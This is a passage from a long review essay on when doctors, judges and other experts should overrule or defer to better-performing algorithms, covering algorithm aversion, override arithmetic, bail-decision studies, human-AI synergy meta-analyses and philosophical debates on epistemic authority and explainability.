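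Bishop and Trout ask for the same two things when philosophers use episodes from history to support a general claim about science, for example that scientists prefer simple theories. Almost any such claim probably has one episode that fits it and another that contradicts it, so readers need to know how common the supporting episodes are compared with the contrary ones, and how common the phenomenon is in general. Bishop and Trout add that, by one count, about 90 per cent of scientists who have ever lived are alive today, while most published case studies are about the 10 per cent who have died. For Alex's story, the missing figures are how many parents got a wrong answer from ChatGPT and how many children like Alex get the right diagnosis from the next doctor anyway.

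Occasionally a medical case proves something by itself. Aronson and Hauben, in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), discuss side effects that leave an unmistakable trace, such as a stone in a patient's body made of the drug. One such stone proves that the drug can form stones but, like the Riemann proof, it doesn't show how often such a result occurs.

A single failure can also refute a claim that something never happens. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, where one case is enough to disprove a general conjecture. Similarly, if a supplier promises that its system never recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, one confirmed case of it doing so disproves the promise, however well the system performs on average.

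Failures also show what kind of mistake a system makes. In a tally of Watson's answers, "Toronto" would be one error among many, but it shows that Watson could ignore a clue's category. The next step would be to test Watson on a few hundred clues with similarly restrictive categories and count how often this happened. Millar and Kerr warn that such an error may not be simple to fix. There may be no bug to remove, and programmers may hesitate to change the code in case they make something else worse. They might have to train the error out, as a teacher would with an inexperienced doctor.

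Alex's case also suggests a plausible but untested idea. Specialists tend to look at their own part of the body, so a program that reads all the notes together might do especially well with illnesses that cause scattered symptoms. Researchers could test this by giving the program and a group of doctors the complete files of several hundred children who went undiagnosed for years, and comparing how many each diagnoses correctly.

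### Why stories persuade people anyway

People often give single cases far more weight than is statistically justified. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared how persuasive stories and statistics are. Stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or they were affected themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when little was at stake or the issue affected somebody else.

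A hospital manager may therefore follow the statistics when comparing two systems in a spreadsheet, but follow a neighbour's story when frightened and in need of treatment. Booth (2020) highlights medical emergencies in *UTA study*, a university press release about the research. These are the same cases in which Millar and Kerr want people to rely on the record.

Dawes and colleagues pointed out that experts such as clinicians, too, remember the times they beat the statistics. Bishop and Trout add that experts rarely get systematic feedback that could correct the impression these memories leave. Job interviewers, for example, never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. Studies have found that unstructured interviews make predictions worse, yet interviewers still trust them, perhaps because each can remember a brilliant candidate who looked less impressive on paper.

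Single failures can be as persuasive as successes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in some experiments were the participant's own. One task was to predict how well business-school students would do. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

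This reaction is partly reasonable, because a failure is stronger evidence than a success. In the example with two systems, a failure favoured the worse one by 3 to 1, while a success favoured the better one by only 9 to 7. But the people in these experiments were choosing between two forecasters, and many responded to the model's mistakes by choosing a human who made bigger ones.

Later experiments suggest that people don't start out with a general dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, and their accuracy suffered. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in how far people relied on human and algorithmic advisers they did not yet know.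 A difference appeared once people knew an adviser that made mistakes, and it went away when they could see that the adviser was learning.

These were forecasting and estimation tasks with small rewards, so doctors with real patients may behave differently. But the results suggest that if a hospital discusses its robot's mistakes at a weekly meeting, it should also discuss the mistakes doctors made on the same kind of case, and give both totals. Otherwise the staff will hear about each of the robot's ten failures in a hundred cases, but may never learn that doctors would have failed in thirty.

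## Do people improve the decisions when they can overrule the system?

A hospital can accept that its robot has the better record and still let doctors overrule it. The best reason to do so is that a doctor may know a rare and decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account. Meehl's followers call this the broken-leg case, after his example of a professor who misses his usual Friday film because he has broken his leg.

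This argument holds even if the human is no better a judge than the system. A child who knew nothing else about the professor could correct the prediction after seeing the plaster cast. The argument also applies to a system with a long and excellent record, because hardly any of the Fridays in that record would involve a broken leg, and nobody could list in advance everything else that might keep a professor at home.

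But most facts that tempt people to overrule a system are less like a broken leg than they seem. The cast is easy to check, it almost settles the question, and the formula definitely hasn't accounted for it. Suppose a bail algorithm recommends releasing a defendant. If the judge learns that the defendant has a one-way ticket abroad for tomorrow, that is close to a broken leg. If the judge notices only that the defendant avoids eye contact, nobody knows whether people who do that are less likely to return to court. And if the judge is worried about the defendant's three missed court dates, the algorithm has probably counted them already.

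*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, says a judge's prediction draws on recorded facts, facts about the case that the algorithm can't see, and noise, such as tiredness or a misleading manner. Letting judges overrule the algorithm adds both the unseen facts and the noise to the decision, so it improves decisions only if those facts help more than the noise hurts.

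### How often must an override be right?

Suppose that exactly one of the robot and the human is right, and that their mistakes do equal harm. Every correct override adds a good outcome and every wrong one removes a good outcome. If a person makes k overrides and a share p of them are right, the number of good outcomes changes by

k × p − k × (1 − p) = k × (2p − 1).

This is positive only if p is more than one half. In the earlier example with a 90 per cent robot and a 70 per cent doctor, ten overrides with six correct gave 10 × 0.2, or two extra good outcomes. Overruling the robot in all 34 disagreements, where the doctor is right only seven times, would mean 20 fewer good outcomes, the same result as letting the doctor decide alone.

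The same figures show how strong a reason for overruling the robot has to be. When the doctor and the robot disagree, the odds that the doctor is right are 7 to 27 before considering anything particular to the case. A clue makes the odds even if it is about four times as common in cases where the doctor is right as in cases where the robot is. If the robot were right 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes were still independent, the clue would have to be 42 times as common. The one-way ticket might be strong enough, but a hunch that was good enough against the weaker robot would not be. People should therefore overrule a system less often as it improves, even if their own judgement has not got worse.

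Mistakes rarely do equal harm. Let a be the harm done if the robot's mistake stands, and b the harm done if the human wrongly overrules it. An override reduces the expected harm if p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which means that

p > b ÷ (a + b).

Suppose the robot would send home a patient with chest pain and the doctor would keep the patient overnight. If sending home somebody with a heart attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, the override is worthwhile when the doctor has more than a 1 in 21 (about 5 per cent) chance of being right. If the robot would keep the patient and the doctor would send the patient home, the doctor needs to be more than 95 per cent sure. A hospital could reasonably make it easy to overrule the robot in the cautious direction and hard to overrule it in the other.

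This doesn't justify admitting everyone, because a well-designed robot would already allow for the difference in harm and would send home only patients whose risk it puts below 5 per cent. To overrule the robot, the doctor would still need some fact that puts this patient's risk above 5 per cent.

### Psychologists who could see the formula's answer

In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a formula for telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones. It added three of a patient's scores on a personality test and subtracted two others. On 861 test profiles the formula was right 70 per cent of the time, while 29 judges averaged 62 per cent. The judges improved when they could see the formula's answer, but every one of them would have done better by always following it.

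With only two possible answers, either the judge or the formula had to be right whenever they disagreed. So a judge who saw the formula's answer and still scored lower than the formula must have been wrong in more than half of his or her overrides.

A smaller study gave a less one-sided result. In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, Leli and Filskov (1984) gave five experienced psychologists and five interns the intelligence-test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. They judged each case first on their own and later with the answer from a formula that compared each person's IQ with their education and occupation.

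| | Correct without the formula's answer | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 15 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Experienced psychologists | 14 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Formula alone | | 20 of 24 |

The formula again scored higher, but the scoring was strict on the humans, because a group got credit for a case only if at least four of its five members were right. Individually, two of the experienced psychologists equalled the formula's 20 once they could see its answer, and another got 21. The gap between 18 and 20 could also easily be chance. The study has too few cases to show that experienced people make a formula's results worse when they can overrule it, but it also gives no good evidence that they improve them.

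Leli and Filskov also asked the raters how sure they were. Among the experienced psychologists, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 when they worked alone and 0.27 when they had the formula's answer. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to when they should overrule the formula.

### Hundreds of experiments with AI

Researchers use the term human-AI synergy when a person and a system together do better than either does alone. This is a much harder test than whether people do better with AI than without it. For example, a doctor whose accuracy rises from 70 to 85 per cent with a robot's help has improved a great deal, but there is no synergy if the robot would have reached 90 per cent alone.

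The largest collection of evidence is *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The same researchers had published a meta-analysis of 370 results in 2024, mostly about older kinds of AI. Both measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly

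g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparator) ÷ standard deviation,

with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread, so dividing by it lets researchers combine an exam marked out of 100 with a task timed in minutes. If exam scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

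| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The two collections share almost no studies, so the later result independently replicates the earlier one. The bottom row is the relevant one for an expert robot, because the robot is by definition better than the average expert.

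The averages hide large differences between studies. In the 2026 collection, about 93 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors would lose 0.35 standard deviations by working with its robot, because they might lose more or might do better than the robot.

The figure for synergy also comes from a small part of the collection, the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, which supplied 171 results. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the average from −0.35 to −0.20. The method of measurement may also explain part of the shortfall. If people and AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and comparing the combination with whichever scored higher makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. With 50 people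 in each group and equally noisy scores for the AI, this would lower g by about 0.08, which is too little to explain the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out other limits. They included only peer-reviewed work in English, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' final checks covered 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models might make synergy more common if people learn to work with them, or rarer if people have less to add.

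A medical trial shows how a person can fail to benefit from a better adviser. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model, whereas the doctors typed their own, so some of the gap may come from better instructions. The trial also used only six cases, and all the facts were already on paper, so the doctors had little chance to notice something relevant that the model hadn't been told.

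### Dividing the work instead

Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 collection when each handled different parts of a task, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a suggestion to test because they examined many overlapping features of the experiments. Perhaps researchers divided the work mainly in tasks that were already easy to divide.

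Theory gives a good reason to expect the pattern, though. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can't tell every case apart but can recognise broad categories. For each category, the person compares their own expected performance with the machine's, then either makes the decision or hands it over without reviewing the result. Unlike someone who can overrule the machine in any case, this person never has to judge whether a particular answer looks wrong.

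Suppose 20 of a surgery's 100 patients are pregnant, and the doctor is right about 19 of those 20 but only 70 per cent of the others. The surgery can buy one of two robots:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 80 other patients | 72 | 76 |
| Correct among 20 pregnant patients | 18 | 10 |
| Total if the robot decides every case | 90 | 86 |
| Total if the doctor takes the pregnant patients | 91 | 95 |

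Robot A has the better record, but Robot B gets better results when it shares the work with a person. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large, so a buyer who knows how the work will be divided should look at the robot's record on the cases it will get. Dividing the work by category depends on recognising the category reliably, which is easier for pregnancy than for "complicated patients".

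### Judges who overrule risk scores

Courts provide some of the best evidence about overrides outside the laboratory, because judges have seen risk scores for years and often reject them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the 62 judges overruled it in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

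A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer miss court or commit crimes while free. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent it rated safest. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they used the differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

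On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm, but the rest did worse, and nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overruled the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar scores. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money,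 and the weaker judges on demographic factors such as race.

The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm missed. They seem to have found most of these on paper rather than by looking at the defendant, since judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A better algorithm might therefore be able to use much of the same information.

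A rule that let only the best 10 per cent of judges overrule the algorithm would be hard to apply. That group is about six people, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases and 110 overrides.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a case where the algorithm did worse than the judge. They randomly chose which of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, would come with a risk assessment and a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25 per cent when the judge had, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation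 every time would have been worse than leaving the judge alone, mainly because it would have meant demanding bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

The judge was a better choice than the algorithm if demanding bail unnecessarily was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing somebody who then missed court. At lower ratios, the data didn't show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the algorithm. These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so they could still change.

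The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, including its threshold for recommending bail instead of release. It recommended bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge working alone demanded it in 25 per cent. An algorithm can rank people well and still have the wrong threshold. When a judge overrules it for being too harsh in general, the remedy is to change the threshold, which would correct every case at once.

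Results from other jobs are also mostly unfavourable to overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse employees. They also cite a study in which radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions became no more accurate on average, unless they also had background information about the patient. That exception fits the broken-leg argument, because the background gave the radiologists something to add to the algorithm's prediction.

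### Following bad advice

An override only helps if the person notices when the system is wrong. Over-reliance means following incorrect advice when one's own first answer was right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic acceptance of AI output as the main way teams of people and AI fail. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial seem to have had the opposite problem and gained little from good advice, so a hospital has to watch for both.

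In the example of a hundred cases, a doctor who wrongly rejects one in ten of the 27 answers that only the robot gets right loses 2.7 good outcomes. To make up for this, the doctor must keep to their own answer in at least 39 per cent of the seven cases where only the doctor is right. Training doctors to be more sceptical of the robot will help only if they become sceptical mainly in those seven cases.

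People may also follow a system because doing so protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases where they didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. One explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can put some of the blame on the algorithm.

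Public pressure doesn't seem to fix this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new crimes hardly changed. A hospital that punishes doctors only for failed overrides would give them a similar reason to agree with the robot, even when they can see it has made a mistake.

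### What should the rules for overriding be?

The evidence counts against letting experts overrule a better system whenever they disagree with it. It doesn't justify abolishing overrides, because some judges improve on the algorithm and a system can be set badly, as seems to have happened in Wisconsin. Narrowing the power to overrule and recording how people use it would keep most of the benefit.

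Staff in Canadian prison and probation services score offenders on a standard form and can then move them to a higher or lower risk category. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) cites a study of 38,689 offenders in which the form's score rated 0.740 for predicting reoffending, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The overrides rated 0.456, which is worse than chance. A much smaller study, with only 19 overrides, found that they helped. In another study, staff overruled the form for about half of sex offenders, almost always to raise their risk category. Staff may well have been reacting to how serious the crime was rather than how likely the person was to commit another.

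To overrule the robot, a doctor should have to name a fact that a colleague could check and that the robot either didn't have or got wrong, such as an allergy on the patient's wristband or a scan that belongs to somebody else. "I have seen a lot of these" would not be enough. The hospital can't list every permitted fact in advance, because the rule has to cover facts nobody anticipated. In an emergency, the doctor could act first and write the reason down afterwards, but before the result is known, so that the result can't influence what the doctor writes.

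Recording the reasons for an override matters because nobody can tell at the time whether the override is correct. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people can measure synergy only once they know the right answers. If the reasons are logged, people can then check them against those answers and use what they learn in the next case.

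The hospital should track how often overrides are right for each reason doctors give, as well as for each doctor. To have a good chance of telling a doctor who is right in 60 per cent of overrides from one who is right in half, it would need about 150 overrides, which might take that doctor years. But if 20 doctors overrule the robot because of a wristband, the hospital can count their cases together and reach a useful number sooner. It also needs fewer cases to identify a highly reliable reason. If nine of the first ten overrides for that reason were right, guessing would do at least that well only about once in 93 tries.

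When a judge detains a defendant whom the system recommended releasing, the defendant can't miss court, so the override never looks like a mistake. Courts can't count such mistakes directly and would have to estimate them by comparing judges.

None of these studies compared restricted overrides with unrestricted ones, so we don't know how much such rules would help. Doctors could also learn to write down acceptable reasons for hunches, but the count would expose this because those reasons would stop predicting who was right. When a reason keeps proving correct, the hospital should ask the supplier to build it into the robot, which can then check every patient's wristband, even when the doctor is too busy to look.

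## Should experts set aside their own judgement, even without an explanation?

Suppose a doctor and the robot have read the same notes and looked at the same scan but reached different diagnoses. The doctor has no extra evidence to point to, such as a wristband, and the robot gives no reasons for its diagnosis. The hospital may forbid her to overrule it. Philosophers have also asked whether someone in her position should still give her own judgement any weight once she knows the better performer's answer.

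Preemption is the view that people should let an authority's judgement replace their own. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for laws and orders, then extended it to expert advice. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz on why people must let such advice replace their own conclusions: "If I do not do that, I do not benefit from it."

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the same view for beliefs in general. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. People should treat someone as an authority when they judge, after careful reflection, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. Zagzebski wanted partly to show that people can reasonably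 accept a church's teaching. But an authority can also be an object or a strategy, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book on the theory in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and this leaves room for a robot.

### When mixing in your own view lowers accuracy

Supporters of preemption rely on the track-record argument. If the robot is right for 90 patients in 100 and the doctor for 70, she probably makes her answer worse whenever she lets her own reading move her away from the robot's.

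Suppose the only possible answers are clot and no clot. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the robot was right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, so a doctor who weighs both opinions correctly will always choose the robot's answer, just as she would if she ignored her own opinion. Considering her own opinion makes her less accurate only if she gives it too much weight. That is easy to do, and the track-record argument is a good reason to guard against it.

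By weighing the robot's opinion against her own, the doctor also learns how confident to be in each answer. When they agree, the robot is right in 63 of 66 cases, or 95 per cent. When they disagree, it is right in only 79 per cent. If she sets her own reading aside, she has the same 90 per cent confidence in every answer and can't tell which third of her patients she should call back for another scan.

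When the answer is a quantity, mixing can even improve it. Suppose the robot's estimates of how much blood a patient has lost are typically off by 100 millilitres and the doctor's by 200, and neither tends to guess high or low. If their errors are independent, an average that gives the robot 80 per cent of the weight and the doctor 20 per cent is typically off by only 89 millilitres. Equal weights would raise the typical error to 112, which is worse than the robot alone. The doctor's estimate deserves some weight only if

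correlation between their errors < robot's typical error ÷ doctor's typical error.

Here the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side might well be larger for two judges who look at the same patient and learned from similar cases, and then giving the doctor's estimate any weight makes the result worse.

So the track-record argument works if the robot's better record covers this kind of case and the doctor either has little information of her own or can't tell how much weight that information deserves.

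McMyler accepts that authority over belief exists, but finds it hard to see how a reason for believing something could work like Raz's reasons for action. A soldier can obey an order he thinks is mistaken, but it is much harder to believe a diagnosis while thinking it mistaken. A hospital can tolerate this difficulty because it needs the doctor to give the treatment the robot has chosen, and she can do that while writing her own diagnosis in the notes.

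### Lange's objections

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that a sufficiently reliable system can be an authority, but argues that people should not let its answers replace their own reasons. Philosophers had already raised three objections to this kind of replacement, called preemption, when the authority is a person. Lange thinks each objection is more serious when the authority is a machine.

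An authority may have missed something that the other person knows. When a system has an excellent record and nobody can see how it reaches its answers, users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor might then not mention the patient's recent trip abroad, assuming that the robot has allowed for it. Lange predicts this behaviour but offers no measurements of it. In experiments, people have ignored good advice from AI as well as followed bad advice.

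Preemption can also keep people loyal to a bad authority. Someone who grew up in a sect may still notice when its leader contradicts himself. Lange argues that AI gives its users fewer such signs, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt and they can't follow its reasoning. This is overstated, since Watson displayed only 14 per cent confidence in its answer "Toronto", and a hospital can test a robot on a thousand old cases in an afternoon.

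Lange's third objection is that if the robot returns only a diagnosis, a doctor who defers to it gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. When she defers to a colleague, she can usually ask for the colleague's reasons. Lange is right that this is a loss, and it may hurt the patient later, because if the treatment fails, the doctor will need some idea of why it should have worked.

### Four grounds for withholding deference

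Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which people weigh the system's answer together with their own reasons. In its detailed form, it tells the doctor to withhold or reconsider her deference on any of four grounds:

1. The case lies outside the system's validated domain.
2. The system shows signs of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
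4. The doctor has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a severe headache. The robot recommends sending her home without a brain scan, but the doctor would scan her. As before, the robot judges 90 out of 100 such patients correctly, and the doctor 70. If no other facts bear on the case, under Lange's rule she should be sent home.

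Now suppose the patient is pregnant, and the hospital never tested the robot on pregnant women. The doctor should stop deferring to the robot, but she would do better to ring an obstetrician than to rely on her own judgement, since her 70 per cent may come from patients who weren't pregnant, as the robot's 90 did.

Suppose instead that the latest monthly check found that the robot had missed three of the last five clots in the veins of the brain. That is a reason to distrust the robot when it sends people home, but not when it orders a scan.

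The doctor's own disagreement doesn't meet the third ground because her record isn't comparable to the robot's, but disagreement from a second robot with an equally good record would. If the two robots disagree and make their mistakes independently, their answers cancel out, so the doctor's opinion decides between them, even though it is the least reliable of the three.

Finally, the patient's husband may tell the doctor that his wife was confused this morning, which nobody has told the robot. Lange suggests giving the robot this fact and asking again, which takes seconds. If the robot still sends the patient home, the doctor no longer has that reason to disagree. If the robot can't take in the fact, the doctor has to judge its importance herself.

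The fourth ground is too easy to meet as it stands. A doctor who wants a scan can almost always name something the robot didn't consider, such as the patient's wince. Lange asks whether the robot missed evidence, but not whether that evidence is strong enough to outweigh the robot's better record.

### Does the rule differ from preemption?

A supporter of preemption can accept the first three grounds, because they are reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question. Zagzebski asks people to defer only when they judge that deferring is more likely to lead them to the truth, and a doctor has no basis for that judgement when nobody has tested the robot on the kind of patient being treated. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemption that lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

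If none of the four grounds for an exception applies, the doctor follows the robot regardless of her own reading of the scan. Lange defines the system's answer as one reason to weigh among others, but under this rule the doctor never weighs it against them.

Lange also wants the doctor to stay engaged, partly so that she keeps her skills. But reading a list of approved uses takes no diagnostic skill, so the rule would preserve hers only if she also made her own diagnosis each time. Bishop and Trout give a reason to be wary of that. They compare an alcoholic who sits in the bar rehearsing the reasons for not drinking with one who stays out of the bar. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before deferring to the robot is like the alcoholic in the bar, because she may be tempted to overrule the robot. The risk may be worth taking if there is time for another test, since she can use her diagnosis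 to tell which of the robot's answers are 95 per cent reliable and which are only 79 per cent reliable.

Lackey (2016) argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. That seems right for the hospital. The doctor should follow the robot when she has only seconds to decide, and use her own opinion as well when the patient can wait for a second scan.

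### The paradox about explanation

Suppose the robot is wrong and the patient's family sues. If a doctor had made the decision, other experts would testify about how and why she made it and whether it was sound. Millar and Kerr point out that perhaps nobody, including the robot's builders, could testify this way about the robot's decision. The hospital could then say only that the robot had the better record.

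Millar and Kerr call this a paradox. The hospital delegated the decision because it wanted to follow the evidence, but the only evidence for any one of the robot's decisions is the robot's record. One of the two authors is "deeply sympathetic" to preferring human intuition in such cases, as the television doctor Gregory House might, but they concede that this does little to help decide who is liable.

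The paradox is less troubling than it sounds, because doctors and pharmacists often rely on treatments that they can't fully explain. A pharmacist who recommends acetaminophen for a fever has trials showing that it works, but no complete account of how. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, make a similar point about aspirin, which doctors used long before anybody understood it. They also see two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Many algorithms change as they take in new information, while aspirin keeps working in the same way. And people, rather than nature, determine how an algorithm works, so a hospital can at least ask for one that it understands.

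A robot's record also differs from a trial of aspirin, which tests the same drug the next patient will take. The robot gives different answers to different patients, and its record is an average over all of them.

### Is a good record enough?

Bishop and Trout think that people trust the feeling of understanding too much. In their view, it is no more a sign of knowledge than "caressing your own shoulder means that someone loves you". One of their examples is a formula that predicts the price of mature red Bordeaux from facts such as the vintage's age and the region's weather. The wine trade reacted very badly to the formula, which accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in auction prices.

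This is a good argument against believing experts just because they tell a satisfying story. It is weaker against explanations that people can test, and the wine formula is easy to explain. Bishop and Trout also report that for many predictions about people, a score that weights every factor equally does about as well as one with carefully chosen weights, provided the factors are the right ones. A parole board may therefore gain little from a system nobody understands. This result doesn't show that a simple score would work for reading brain scans.

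Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the use of opaque systems in medicine. They rely on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's results if the process that produced them usually gives trustworthy results. On this view, a doctor may trust a calculated dose of chemotherapy even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether they depend on quirks of the model, from its history of successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

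Durán and Jongsma also argue that using one program to explain another only gives doctors another program to trust. If the explanation is a heat map of the parts of a scan that led to the diagnosis, the doctor has to trust the heat map, which may come from an equally opaque process. But by their own standard, she doesn't need to follow that process either, as long as she has evidence that it is reliable. Researchers can get some by blacking out the highlighted parts of the scan and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma deny that trust requires transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary.

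Even a reliable answer doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the algorithm completely. A robot with authority to treat would have to choose between these policies, and somebody would have to decide how it should choose.

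Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay involved in the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### Does an authority have to understand?

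The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that some AI systems may be artificial epistemic authorities ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). On Hauswald's account, as Lange reports it, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, but need not have beliefs or be able to give reasons. Lange adds that authority is relative. The same robot could be an authority for a trainee but not for a leading specialist.

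In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. But in experiments, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. If the doctor and the robot together get 84 cases right and the robot alone gets 90, the doctor's understanding of medicine gives patients little reason to prefer the pair. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine could reply that this doctor has not successfully made the system part of her own thinking, but then many doctors with good robots would not count as hybrid experts.

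In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that large language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. That is a good reason to make somebody else answer for what they do, but a weak reason to disbelieve their output, since cooks are right to trust the readings of a kitchen scale, which isn't accountable either.

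Other philosophers have tried to make it matter less what we call an AI system. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, as a model for answering particular questions, without claiming that they really are. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of authority, and that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". Which of them is right makes little difference to the doctor with the headache patient, because her reason to defer is the robot's record with similar patients, and that reason is equally good whatever the robot is called.

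### What an explanation would add

Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice reasons not to defer. Explanations could help users notice those reasons. A doctor can't tell whether the robot lacked a piece of evidence unless she knows what it used, although a plain list of inputs may be enough.

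Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that rightly learns to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the algorithm keeps making the same diagnosis, and some patients have operations they don't need. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody can tell whether a tumour would have stayed harmless if the surgeon had left it in. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the problem. But if the algorithm showed that the patient's address was the deciding factor, anyone who knew the factory had closed could point out the mistake with the first patient.

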